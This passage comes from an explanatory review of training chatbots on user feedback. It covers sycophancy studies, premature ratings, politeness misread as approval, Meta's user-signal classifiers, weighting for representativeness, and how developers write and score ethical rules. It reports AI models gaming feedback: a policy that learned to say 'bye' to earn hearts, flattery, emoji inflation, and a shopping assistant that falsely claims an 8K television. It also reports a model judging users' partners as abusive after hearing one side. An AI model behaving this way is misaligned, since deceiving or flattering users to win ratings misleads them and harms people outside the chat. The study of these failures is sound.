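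The same replies made participants' judgement worse, or at least more one-sided. In the live conversations, those who had talked to the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They often described such models as "objective" or "fair". A reward model trained on their ratings would learn to score sycophantic replies highly.

None of the personal traits that Cheng and colleagues measured significantly changed the preference for sycophantic replies, so a more varied pool of raters would probably not cancel it out. The effect had the same direction in all three experiments, but its size in a real product is less certain. Participants only said they intended to return, and all of them were in the United States. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval.

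### Judging too early

A user who rates advice at the end of a conversation is partly rating the result they expect, and the advice itself shapes that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, analysed this problem for chatbots that advise shoppers. In simplified form, the value of a reply $y$ as the user sees it at the time, and its value once the outcome is clear, are

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid y)}\big[U(s)\big], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s)\big].$$

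Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and $U(s)$ is the value of the user's decision in that state. $b$ is the user's belief after reading the reply, and $P$ is the real probability. The policy can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by changing $b$, but this doesn't change $P$.

Suppose a user needs an 8K television and the shop has none. Buying an 8K television is worth 1, buying any other is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one of the televisions has 8K, and the user is 90% convinced, the user expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but it is actually worth −1. A truthful reply leads to no purchase, which is worth 0 both now and later, so the lie gets better immediate feedback than the truth.

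Liang and colleagues trained one model on a simulated shopper's immediate feedback and another on feedback the shopper gave after learning more about the outcome. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the models and rated it twice, before and after learning whether they had bought the right thing.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
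| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is what a thumbs-up button would record, and it shows almost no difference between the two models.

The same problem seems to occur outside the laboratory. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, describes users who accepted ready-made messages for partners or employers with replies such as "perfect" and "I'll send this". In one group of about 50 other cases, users had sent messages like these to partners or relatives and came back to say they regretted it, some adding "it wasn't me". Such regret is rarely visible, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. Collecting ratings later doesn't always help either, because most of the users who had acted on false beliefs that the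 chatbot had confirmed still held those beliefs afterwards and would presumably still have given favourable ratings.

### Politeness, strategic praise and organised voting

The most common insincere feedback may be courtesy. In some of Kongsilp's shopping runs, the simulated users behaved more like real people and sometimes gave up politely. One asked for a pair of loafers, the model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The model that read the reactions scored this as a complete success. After training on one to three such attempts on the first night, three of five runs collapsed to test scores between 0 and 3 out of 100, while scores in runs that used true outcomes rose from 13 to 62.

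So few examples could do so much damage because the model had little else to learn from on the first night. A large model trained on millions of reactions should be less fragile. But using a larger model to interpret the reactions may not prevent politeness from being misread. Kongsilp used a 32-billion-parameter model to label training data for the smaller one, and it classified half of the politely unhappy messages and half of the sarcastic ones as approval.

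Some users also praise a chatbot to get something out of it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined the requests that led to praise in two public collections of conversations: WildChat, and LMSYS, which comes from a site where people compare anonymous models. In both, these requests were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers noticed that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. The requests that led to praise were the best written in WildChat but the worst written in LMSYS, where many came from people trying to talk the model into a harmful task. Praise can therefore be more reliable evidence in one product than in another.

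Some users distort feedback deliberately. Trolls may reward offensive replies for fun, and an organised group may vote together to promote a viewpoint or a product. When Meta trained its chatbot BlenderBot 3x on public conversations, its researchers looked for ways to learn from helpful users without learning from people who were trying to trick the chatbot into toxic replies.

Organised voting could also bias the feedback. In the earlier example, suppose 30% of the votes come from people who always approve of the flattering reply and always reject the honest one. Approval of the honest reply falls from 0.70 to 0.49, and approval of the flattering reply rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Collecting more votes with the same mixture would not correct this bias. Rare signals are more vulnerable because a small group can account for a large share of them.

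### Reactions that are not about the reply

A complaint can be sincere and correct and still be a poor basis for general training. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe was fine, given what the user had told the chatbot. The researchers used a language model to sort real complaints and corrections, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. A human checked a sample of these classifications and agreed with 86%.

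This may be one reason why Liu and colleagues found user feedback so noisy as a learning signal. They took requests where users had complained about the original reply and had GPT-4o-mini write new replies, either from scratch or after reading the complaint. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on 20,000 of these replies. With data from WildChat, Vicuna-7B scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, when the replies were written using the complaints (6.86 versus 6.38 without them). But it scored lower on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests (23.4 versus 28.0), as did Mistral-7B (31.8 versus 51.7). Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when a request already states everything the user wants.

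They also tried using praise and complaints as the labels for KTO, which trains on separate good and bad examples. The results were mixed. Vicuna-7B's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data, while Mistral-7B's rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat data.

Some of the noise came from errors in detecting feedback. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every message in a set of conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback that human readers had marked, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

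Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation instead. They planted an error in each of 2,000 good replies and asked models to improve them, with or without feedback about the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without it. For the cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the error, they asked a stronger language model which version was better. It chose the corrected reply 81% of the time for Qwen3-8B but only 55% for Gemini, which is little better than chance.

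With real complaints the judge did worse still, at 54% and 34%. Those figures are less reliable, because the automatic check of whether a complaint had been dealt with agreed only weakly with human checkers. The experiments also tested single corrections rather than training, so they don't overturn Liu and colleagues' results. But most of the gains and losses reported for learning from users' messages are based on judgements by language models, which seem to miss some improvements that only a user could have pointed out.

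### Meta's attempt to use several signals

Nie and colleagues tested several user signals in a large product. They trained classifiers to predict whether the user would continue within ten minutes, react with a heart, give a thumbs up, give a thumbs down, or write a comment about the reply. The classifiers for continuing and for thumbs up looked promising in a small study. Their scores correlated strongly with those of the main reward model, which the team had trained on annotators' preferences, and they ranked different versions of the chatbot in a similar way.

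The team nevertheless concluded that the classifiers were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, because they had picked up four biases:

- Users often gave no thumbs up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, and saved it for the final answer. The classifier came to prefer wordy answers to useful questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the classifier favoured flattery. The team compares this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in GPT-4o.
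- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. The classifier could predict reactions by recognising the activity, without assessing the reply.
- The classifier paid too much attention to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the latest reply.

Some of these biases are more dangerous than others because the policy can exploit them. Suppose a classifier scores a reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ as $q(x,y) + s(x)$. The activity and the user's earlier mood affect only $s$. They make the classifier look more accurate than it is, but they add the same amount to the score of every possible reply, so the policy can't exploit them. Wordiness and flattery affect $q$, and the policy can produce as much of either as the classifier rewards. The Meta AI policy that learned to say "bye" to earn hearts exploited a bias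 of this kind.

Version 12 of the characters is an example of over-optimisation. In the A/B test of version 11, the average share of days on which people used the product rose by 4.5%, and the amount of use among active users rose by 18.2%. For version 12, the first measure rose by only 0.05% and the second fell by 2.9%. Yet a reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for most successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

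Nie and colleagues cite this failure as a reason not to optimise user signals directly. But they attribute it mainly to the policy over-optimising the reward model, and they don't say how much the user-signal classifiers contributed. So version 12 is good evidence against over-optimising any reward model, but weaker evidence against user signals in particular. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60%, keeps it below 65%, and treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning.

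They kept the classifiers that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs up, but only to help rank candidate replies. A model writes several replies to a real prompt, and the highest-ranked one becomes an example for supervised training if it is good enough. This limits the effect of a biased signal, because choosing one reply out of $k$ can multiply the probability of any particular reply by at most $k$. If the model writes a needless goodbye 1% of the time, picking the best of four candidates can raise that to no more than 4%, whereas reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. Repeating the process weakens the protection, since a second round that starts from 4% could reach 16%.

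### Other remedies

The most direct way to avoid premature judgement is to collect ratings after the outcome is known, but developers may wait weeks for an outcome or never see it. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model to simulate what would follow from the user's decision, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving a rating. The predictor doesn't see the chatbot's advice, so the policy gains nothing by giving misleading advice. Training with simulated outcomes on shopping conversations alone also raised a model's average score on a set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback left it at 0.43. The method suits decisions with a checkable result, such as whether a television has 8K. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need a more elaborate method, and it is hard to imagine a trustworthy simulation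 of how the quarrel with the sister would turn out.

Developers can counter trolls and organised voting by giving each user a trust score and weighting their feedback by it. The score might depend on how closely the user's past ratings of a set of test replies match those of experts. In the voting example, reducing the weight of the insincere 30% to a tenth of everyone else's cuts their share of the total weight to 4%. The honest reply then scores 0.67 and the flattering one 0.52, so the honest reply ranks higher again. But the participants who preferred sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were sincere. If the trust score instead measured agreement with other users, these participants would score well, and people who sincerely held a minority view would score badly.

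Filtering out unclear reactions helps prevent politeness from being mistaken for approval. Kongsilp rebuilt the model that read reactions so that it first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. The share of give-ups and polite complaints that it misclassified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. However, it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70% for the old version.

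With this filter, four of five shopping runs scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by runs in which the judge knew the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after training on a single example of politely giving up. The four successful runs later declined to 9–22 by day 60, even though at most a tenth of their training examples were failures. The filter let through about two examples a day, compared with 20 in the runs with true outcomes. Having so few examples may be the cause, but Kongsilp leaves the question open because earlier runs with even fewer kept their gains for two weeks.

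Letting the model judge its own work was no better, with runs averaging 55 after one week and 27 after two. Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, final scores tended to be lower when a larger share of the training examples were failures (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The models were tiny, the users were simulated, and the main skill learned was completing a purchase, so the study is better evidence of how learning from users can go wrong than of how often it does.

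Developers can also track style. Nie and colleagues count features such as length, emojis and stock phrases in preferred and rejected replies, and again after each stage of training. A sudden rise may indicate a shortcut. Hiding a feature from the reward model is not enough to control it. When they deleted all emojis before scoring, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. They now clean the training prompts as well.

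Tracking style does little against sycophancy itself, because a policy could drop the emojis and compliments and still produce replies telling people that they were right. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human tone and others in a neutral, machine-like one, and the tone made no significant difference to how strongly a sycophantic reply affected people's judgement.

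## Checking whose views the feedback represents

Even a sincere and well-informed reaction reflects only one person's view. Developers who train on the average of many reactions assume that the people who react represent all users, and that users represent everyone the replies affect. Developers can partly measure and correct the error in the first assumption. The second leaves out affected people who can't give feedback because they never see the chat.

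### Who reacts, and to what

Ratings are rare in workplace tools too. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzes nine weeks of logs from 372 Google programmers who used an internal coding assistant. The programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in only 2% of their conversations.

Dissatisfied users may leave without giving feedback, so silence doesn't mean that a conversation went well. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), some people said they stopped correcting a chatbot once it had got basic things wrong more than twice. Others dropped the task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. Liu and colleagues found more written feedback in later turns of the LMSYS conversations, so someone who asks one question, gets a poor answer and leaves will rarely contribute.

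Some of those people leave for good. Nam and colleagues found that programmers who stopped using the assistant had tended to write more negative messages in the preceding weeks, though the correlation was weak (0.15). The study included only people who had made more than ten requests, which was about the median, so it missed many who left early. Departures can make a product look better than it is. If 60 of 100 users approve of a chatbot and 30 of the other 40 leave, approval rises from 60% to 86% even though the replies haven't changed.

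Han and colleagues found that the Meta AI users who gave hearts were often bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. After the researchers trained the policy to earn hearts, the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Everyone gets the same policy, so people who wanted help with a tax form also got the more cheerful tone.

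The mix of raters can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* analyzes more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share that could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether people were using Claude differently or different people were rating it. The share may have risen because better models make fewer simple mistakes, so users complain about those mistakes less and personal conversations make up more of the sample. Users also gave the potentially harmful conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

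### Weighting the reactions

If developers know how often each group reacts, they can correct for the difference. Suppose occasional users receive 90% of a chatbot's replies and react to 0.05% of them, while companionship users receive 10% and react to 0.55%. Overall, one reply in a thousand gets a reaction, as in Meta AI, but companionship users supply 55% of the reactions.

| Group | Replies | Reactions | Weight per reaction | Weighted total |
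|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 900,000 | 450 | 1/0.0005 = 2,000 | 900,000 |
| Companionship | 100,000 | 550 | 1/0.0055 ≈ 182 | 100,000 |

Weighting each reaction by the inverse of its group's reaction rate restores the 90:10 split. Suppose the reactions are thumbs up or down on a new, more affectionate tone, and 80% of the companionship reactions and 40% of the occasional ones are thumbs up. The plain average is 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 62% in favour. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 44%, so after the correction most of the feedback is against the new tone.

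The price is a noisier estimate, because a few heavily weighted clicks now decide most of the result. A standard rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted reactions that would be as informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of reaction $i$. Here it gives 550 for the 1,000 reactions, which widens the margin of error by about 35%. That is a good bargain for removing an error of 18 points. But if occasional users reacted ten times less often, each of their 45 clicks would have a weight of 20,000, and all 595 reactions together would be worth only about 55. Developers can cap the weights to reduce the noise, at the cost of letting some of the bias back in.

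These weights make the feedback representative of replies rather than people, so users who receive more replies still have more influence. If each companionship user in the example sent three times as many messages, the group would supply 79% of the reactions. After weighting, it would still have 25% of the influence, although it made up only 10% of the people. To count people equally, a developer must also divide each person's weight by the number of replies that person received.

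*Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes another way to limit heavy contributors. Volunteers on the Tournesol platform compare videos, and the scoring method follows the principle "one contributor, one unit force", which limits how much any one person can change the overall score. This works only if people can't open extra accounts, so the platform verifies contributors through email addresses at trusted institutions. Hoang and colleagues admit that this excludes most potential contributors. Protecting feedback from manipulation can therefore make it less representative.

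Weighting cannot recover the views of people who never react. If nobody in a group reacts, there are no reactions to weight. If only some members are silent, weighting counts them as agreeing with the members who react. Suppose half of the occasional users never react, and 20% of that half would like the affectionate tone, compared with 40% of the other half. True support is then 35%, but the weighted estimate is still 44%, and the error can't be detected from the log.

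The method also fails if people's opinion of a reply affects whether they react to it. Suppose a group is satisfied with 80% of replies, but they react to 1 in 1,000 good replies and 1 in 100 bad ones. Out of 100,000 replies, the developer sees 80 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, an approval rate of 29%. A developer who knew that bad replies were ten times as likely to draw a reaction could multiply the thumbs up by ten and recover the 80% figure. But a developer who thought they were only five times as likely would get 67%.

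Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured this problem in a simulation at Cisco. They used GPT-4's scores for replies in a public dataset as the true quality, then generated thumbs data in which some kinds of interaction were up to 30 times as likely as others to get a rating. The plain average of these ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical model, which groups conversations by topic, was wrong by 4 to 13 points with rough prior information about response rates and by 22 to 33 points without it. They argue that operators can get this information from the feedback channel. However, a raw count of thumbs up and down reflects both how good the replies were and how readily people react, so a developer would be wise to ask a random sample of users as well.

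### How much people disagree

The more people's preferences differ, the more it matters who is in the sample. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, rated replies from up to four models on a sliding scale, and continued with their favourite. The team asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about subjects that divide their community. The 8,011 conversations produced 68,371 ratings.

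The models' ranking depended on who was judging. Compared with its overall rank, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. The team then simulated letting a small sample of participants pick one model for everybody. Small samples picked worse models more often, and samples from a single group tended to pick models that suited other people less well. In the American data, choices by 100 white participants seemed to suit the whole population better than choices by 100 representative ones, but they left non-white people worse off, which an average over all users would have hidden. No model satisfied everyone. The most popular one had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice among the replies shown.

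PRISM's participants were all English-speaking adults who did paid tasks online, so it includes no feedback from children or from people who chat only in another language.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests in a local language and chose among four replies to each. Two of the replies reflected opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, and a third balanced them. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The range of these replies covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

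Users can react only to the replies they see. A user who would have liked a religious answer to a message about grief can't reward one that the chatbot never writes, and reweighting the existing reactions won't reveal that preference. Zhang and colleagues found that four ordinary samples from a model included a traditional reply only 15% of the time on average. When they asked the model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. A developer could do something similar in a live product by occasionally letting users choose between deliberately different replies.

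### What a single reward does with disagreement

Even with comparisons from a perfectly representative set of users, fitting one reward model means combining their preferences by some rule, whether or not anyone chose it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to data with hidden context, with every pair of replies compared equally often, ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

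In the medication example, suppose 60% of users rank cheering the user on (A) first, urging a call to the doctor (B) second, and refusing (C) last, while the other 40% rank B first, C second, and A last.

| Reply | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although most users prefer A. This result is good here but fragile. If the developer never shows anyone reply C, users compare only A and B, and A wins, so the choice of which replies to compare can decide which one the policy learns. Users can also change the result by lying. If A's supporters pretend to like B even less than C, B's average falls to 40% and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people whose feedback trains a model have this incentive to misreport.

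Comparisons also don't record how much each person gains or loses. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government award for students from poorer ones. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10, mentioning it brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But users prefer the answer without the grant in four comparisons out of five, so the reward model scores the answer that mentions it lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always show which option has the higher average benefit.

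The theorem covers only comparisons. A classifier trained on reactions does not depend on which other replies a reply is compared with, but it still counts a thumbs up from someone who was mildly amused as much as one from someone who found out how to pay for university.

### Alternatives to one score for everybody

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the reward model should output a range of possible scores for each reply, with a wider range where people are likely to disagree. They tested this on Anthropic data in which annotators had sometimes picked the more helpful reply and sometimes the less harmful one, but they didn't tell the model which instruction applied. When they trained on only one kind of judgement, differences between replies explained 89% or 77% of the variation in one model's scores, depending on the kind. When they trained on the mixture, those differences explained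 only 53%, so the method had detected the hidden conflict.

The researchers then scored each reply cautiously, using the bottom 1% of its range. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The best cautious version preferred it 13% of the time, but was 2 points less accurate at judging helpfulness. A wide range shows that people disagree, but not who is right. Cautious scoring therefore gives something like a veto to anyone who strongly dislikes a reply, including people who object to accurate medical advice, and it favours bland answers on contested subjects.

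*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes a separate reward $r_g$ for each group $g$ and a policy that makes the worst-off group as satisfied as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_g\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big].$$

If one reply gives a majority a reward of 0.9 and a minority 0.2, while another gives both 0.6, this rule picks the second, however small the minority is. In one experiment, the policy learned to write text that was both positive and short, satisfying groups that cared about different qualities. Those wishes are easy to combine, so the result is weak evidence that the rule works for groups that want opposite things. The rule also needs rewards on comparable scales. If developers in the earlier example used the raw chance of a reaction as the reward, occasional users would nearly always look worst off because they seldom click. The rule also gives a group that wants harmful replies the same protection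 as any other group.

The remaining option is to give each person their own reward function. Jin and colleagues' user profiles were a step in this direction, and the best test with real people is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries about two years later. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which: a standard Llama model, a version trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, a version that also learned a separate representation of each participant, and a model that received a description of the participant in its prompt.

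Participants rated the personal version 5.8 points above the standard model on a 100-point scale, and the version trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points above it. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a varied group of people, and adapting to the individual added about 1.5 points. The description in the prompt lowered ratings by 3.6 points, partly because it led to shorter replies. Training on preferences also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both traits. A personal reward gives each user more of what they approve of, which is risky for someone who wants a chatbot to confirm a delusion.

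Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a language model could stand in for absent people. Given a participant's profile and the four conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings matched their stated favourite 69% of the time. The simulation got the overall ranking nearly right but predicted individual preferences poorly.

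### People only the ethical term can represent

Every method so far starts from users' reactions, so none of them can represent people outside the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, the false beliefs that conversations risked giving users were most often about what somebody else thought or felt. The moral judgements users left to Claude were most often about people in their lives. Claude called some users' partners "narcissistic" or "abusive" after hearing one side, and some users cited its verdicts to justify increasingly aggressive action against relatives and neighbours. A user pleased with such a verdict can give it a thumbs up, but that rating does not include the partner's view. *Who's in Charge?* measured risks to users and excluded conversations with malicious users, so it does not estimate the harm to others.

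The ethical term in the objective has to explicitly include harm to people who are affected by a reply but give no feedback on it. Suppose a user asks whether their partner is a narcissist. A reply that says yes gets a user reward of 0.9, and a reply that points out the model has heard only one side gets 0.5. If the ethical term counts only harm to the user, that harm might be 0.1 for the first reply and 0 for the second. Subtracting it with a penalty weight of 1 leaves the first reply ahead, 0.8 to 0.5. Adding 0.5 for the likely harm to the partner lowers the first reply's score to 0.3, so the second reply scores higher.

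The same term has to protect some people who do use the chatbot. Children may sincerely like replies that are bad for them, so giving their reactions more weight would not keep them safe. Students who need to hear about a grant may be too few to change the average, but a rule against withholding important information can still protect them. The people who write and apply such rules are also a small sample of the public, which is one reason some developers ask for public input. The rules still have to come from a source other than users' reactions, because a cost model trained on users' complaints would assign zero cost to ignoring the partner's side of the story.

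## Writing the ethical rules and turning them into a score

Training a policy requires a number for each reply, so developers have to turn rules such as "don't encourage people to harm themselves" into scores. They first write down what counts as wrong, then build a system that scores replies against those rules. Both steps involve moral choices, and mistakes in either end up in the penalty that the objective subtracts.

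### From harm lists to constitutions

The simplest way to write the rules is as a list of harms. Dai and colleagues used 14 categories, including hate speech, violence, financial crime, self-harm and child abuse, and their annotators labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Such a list is quick to apply but leaves a lot to the annotator's judgement. One of the categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics", so a strict annotator could mark a balanced explanation of abortion law as unsafe.

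Asking annotators about one short, specific rule at a time gives them a narrower question than "is this harmful?" and shows developers which rule the model broke. In 2022, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind trained the chatbot Sparrow to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. They asked people to try to trick Sparrow into breaking one particular rule, then to judge whether it had. They used these judgements to train a model that predicts, from a rule and a conversation, whether Sparrow broke the rule. After Sparrow's training, people who tried could still get it to break a rule 8% of the time.

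OpenAI and Anthropic publish far longer documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some of the Spec's rules are hard limits, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb, which neither users nor developers can override. Others are defaults, such as those for tone, which apply until someone asks for something different. For unclear cases, the Spec lists considerations to weigh and gives short examples of good and bad replies. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the good reply supplies the plan while the bad one starts with the ethics of selling tobacco.

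OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a case. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that organise the new text: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The update also drops much of the detailed advice on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious fault in a text used for scoring, because graders rarely need help with easy cases.

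Anthropic relies even more on judgement. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a document that explains the reasons behind its guidance. Sibarium's *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (2026) describes it as an 84-page text meant to instil good judgement and ethical character instead of setting out a fixed list of rules. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* names Claude as its primary audience, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people.

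Longer documents cover more situations but are harder to turn into a score. A grader can check whether a reply contains instructions for a bomb, but has to interpret whether it shows care, so two graders may score that quite differently.

### Who writes the rules

Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and people from several departments approve the final updates. Anthropic says that many people inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models, contributed to its constitution.

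Both companies have also asked the public for input. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and tended to describe good behaviour rather than prohibit bad behaviour. A model trained on it was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's rules and showed less social bias. But researchers had to merge and edit the public's statements before training, so they also influenced the result.

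OpenAI first ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It acknowledged that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, but used early findings to make some changes. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, as part of what it calls collective alignment, and found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit this work with several improvements to the September 2025 version. The public's role was advisory, since OpenAI decided how to use the responses in each case.

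### A cost model trained on harm labels

Dai and colleagues' cost model learns from two kinds of human judgement, a ranking of replies by harmfulness and a label that marks each reply harmful or harmless. For one pair of replies, the cost model's loss is

$$L_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big).$$

- $y_h$ is the reply that the annotator ranked as more harmful, and $y_l$ is the other one.
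- $C$ is the cost that the model predicts. It can be any positive or negative number.
- $s_h$ and $s_l$ are the labels, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless.
- The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss from RLHF, with harmfulness in place of quality. It pushes the more harmful reply's cost above the other's.
- The other two terms push harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it.

Suppose the annotator labelled $y_h$ harmful and $y_l$ harmless, and the model gives them costs of 2 and −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If the model instead gives costs of 3 and 0.5, the order is still correct, but the harmless reply now has a positive cost when it should have a negative one. Its label term rises to 0.97 and the total to 1.10.

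The label terms fix the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons alone can't do because adding 10 to every cost leaves them unchanged. Dai and colleagues interpret zero as the cost of an imaginary reply on the border between safe and unsafe. A real reply with cost $C$ is more harmful than this imaginary one with probability $\sigma(C)$, which is 88% for a cost of 2 and 27% for a cost of −1. A fixed border also lets developers set a limit on cost, which Dai and colleagues' training method requires.

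Over three rounds of training, their cost models correctly classified 85–96% of replies as safe or unsafe, using a score of zero as the cutoff, but correctly identified the worse reply in only 74–76% of test pairs.

The annotators found the second question hard too. They agreed with one another 66.5% of the time on safety and 69.0% on helpfulness, but only 61.7% when Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference instead. In spot checks, the researchers' agreement with the annotators also fell, from at least 90% to below 80%. Separating the questions therefore produces more consistent data, although it raised agreement among annotators by only 5 to 7 points. Annotators also need some training, because they may find it unnatural to call a reply helpful when it explains how to commit a crime. Dai and colleagues wrote two sets of guidelines and kept only 70 of about 200 candidate annotators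 after a test.

### Can comparisons make a safe reply look unsafe?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that this kind of cost model has a structural flaw. When annotators compare two safe replies, they still have to call one of them more harmful, which raises that reply's cost. For $k$ replies to a prompt, there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs but only $k$ safety labels, so five replies give ten pairs and 20 replies give 190. They conclude that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and cause the model to score a safe reply as unsafe.

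Their example has two replies that annotators labelled safe. The first has a fixed cost of −0.9. The second has an unknown cost $C_2$, and annotators always rank it as more harmful than the first. If the comparison counts $N$ times and the label $k$ times, the best value of $C_2$ satisfies

$$k\,\sigma(C_2) = N\,\sigma(-0.9 - C_2).$$

The left side is the label's downward pressure on the cost, and the right side is the upward pressure from the comparisons. With $k=5$ and $N=10$, the two balance at a cost of about 0.1, so the model scores a safe reply as unsafe.

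But this way of counting doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, in which every pair brings both of its labels with it. Ten pairs contribute ten comparison terms and 20 label terms. In the example, each comparison that pushes the second reply up now comes with a label term that pushes it down, and the balance becomes

$$\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(-0.9 - C_2), \qquad\text{so}\qquad C_2 = -0.45.$$

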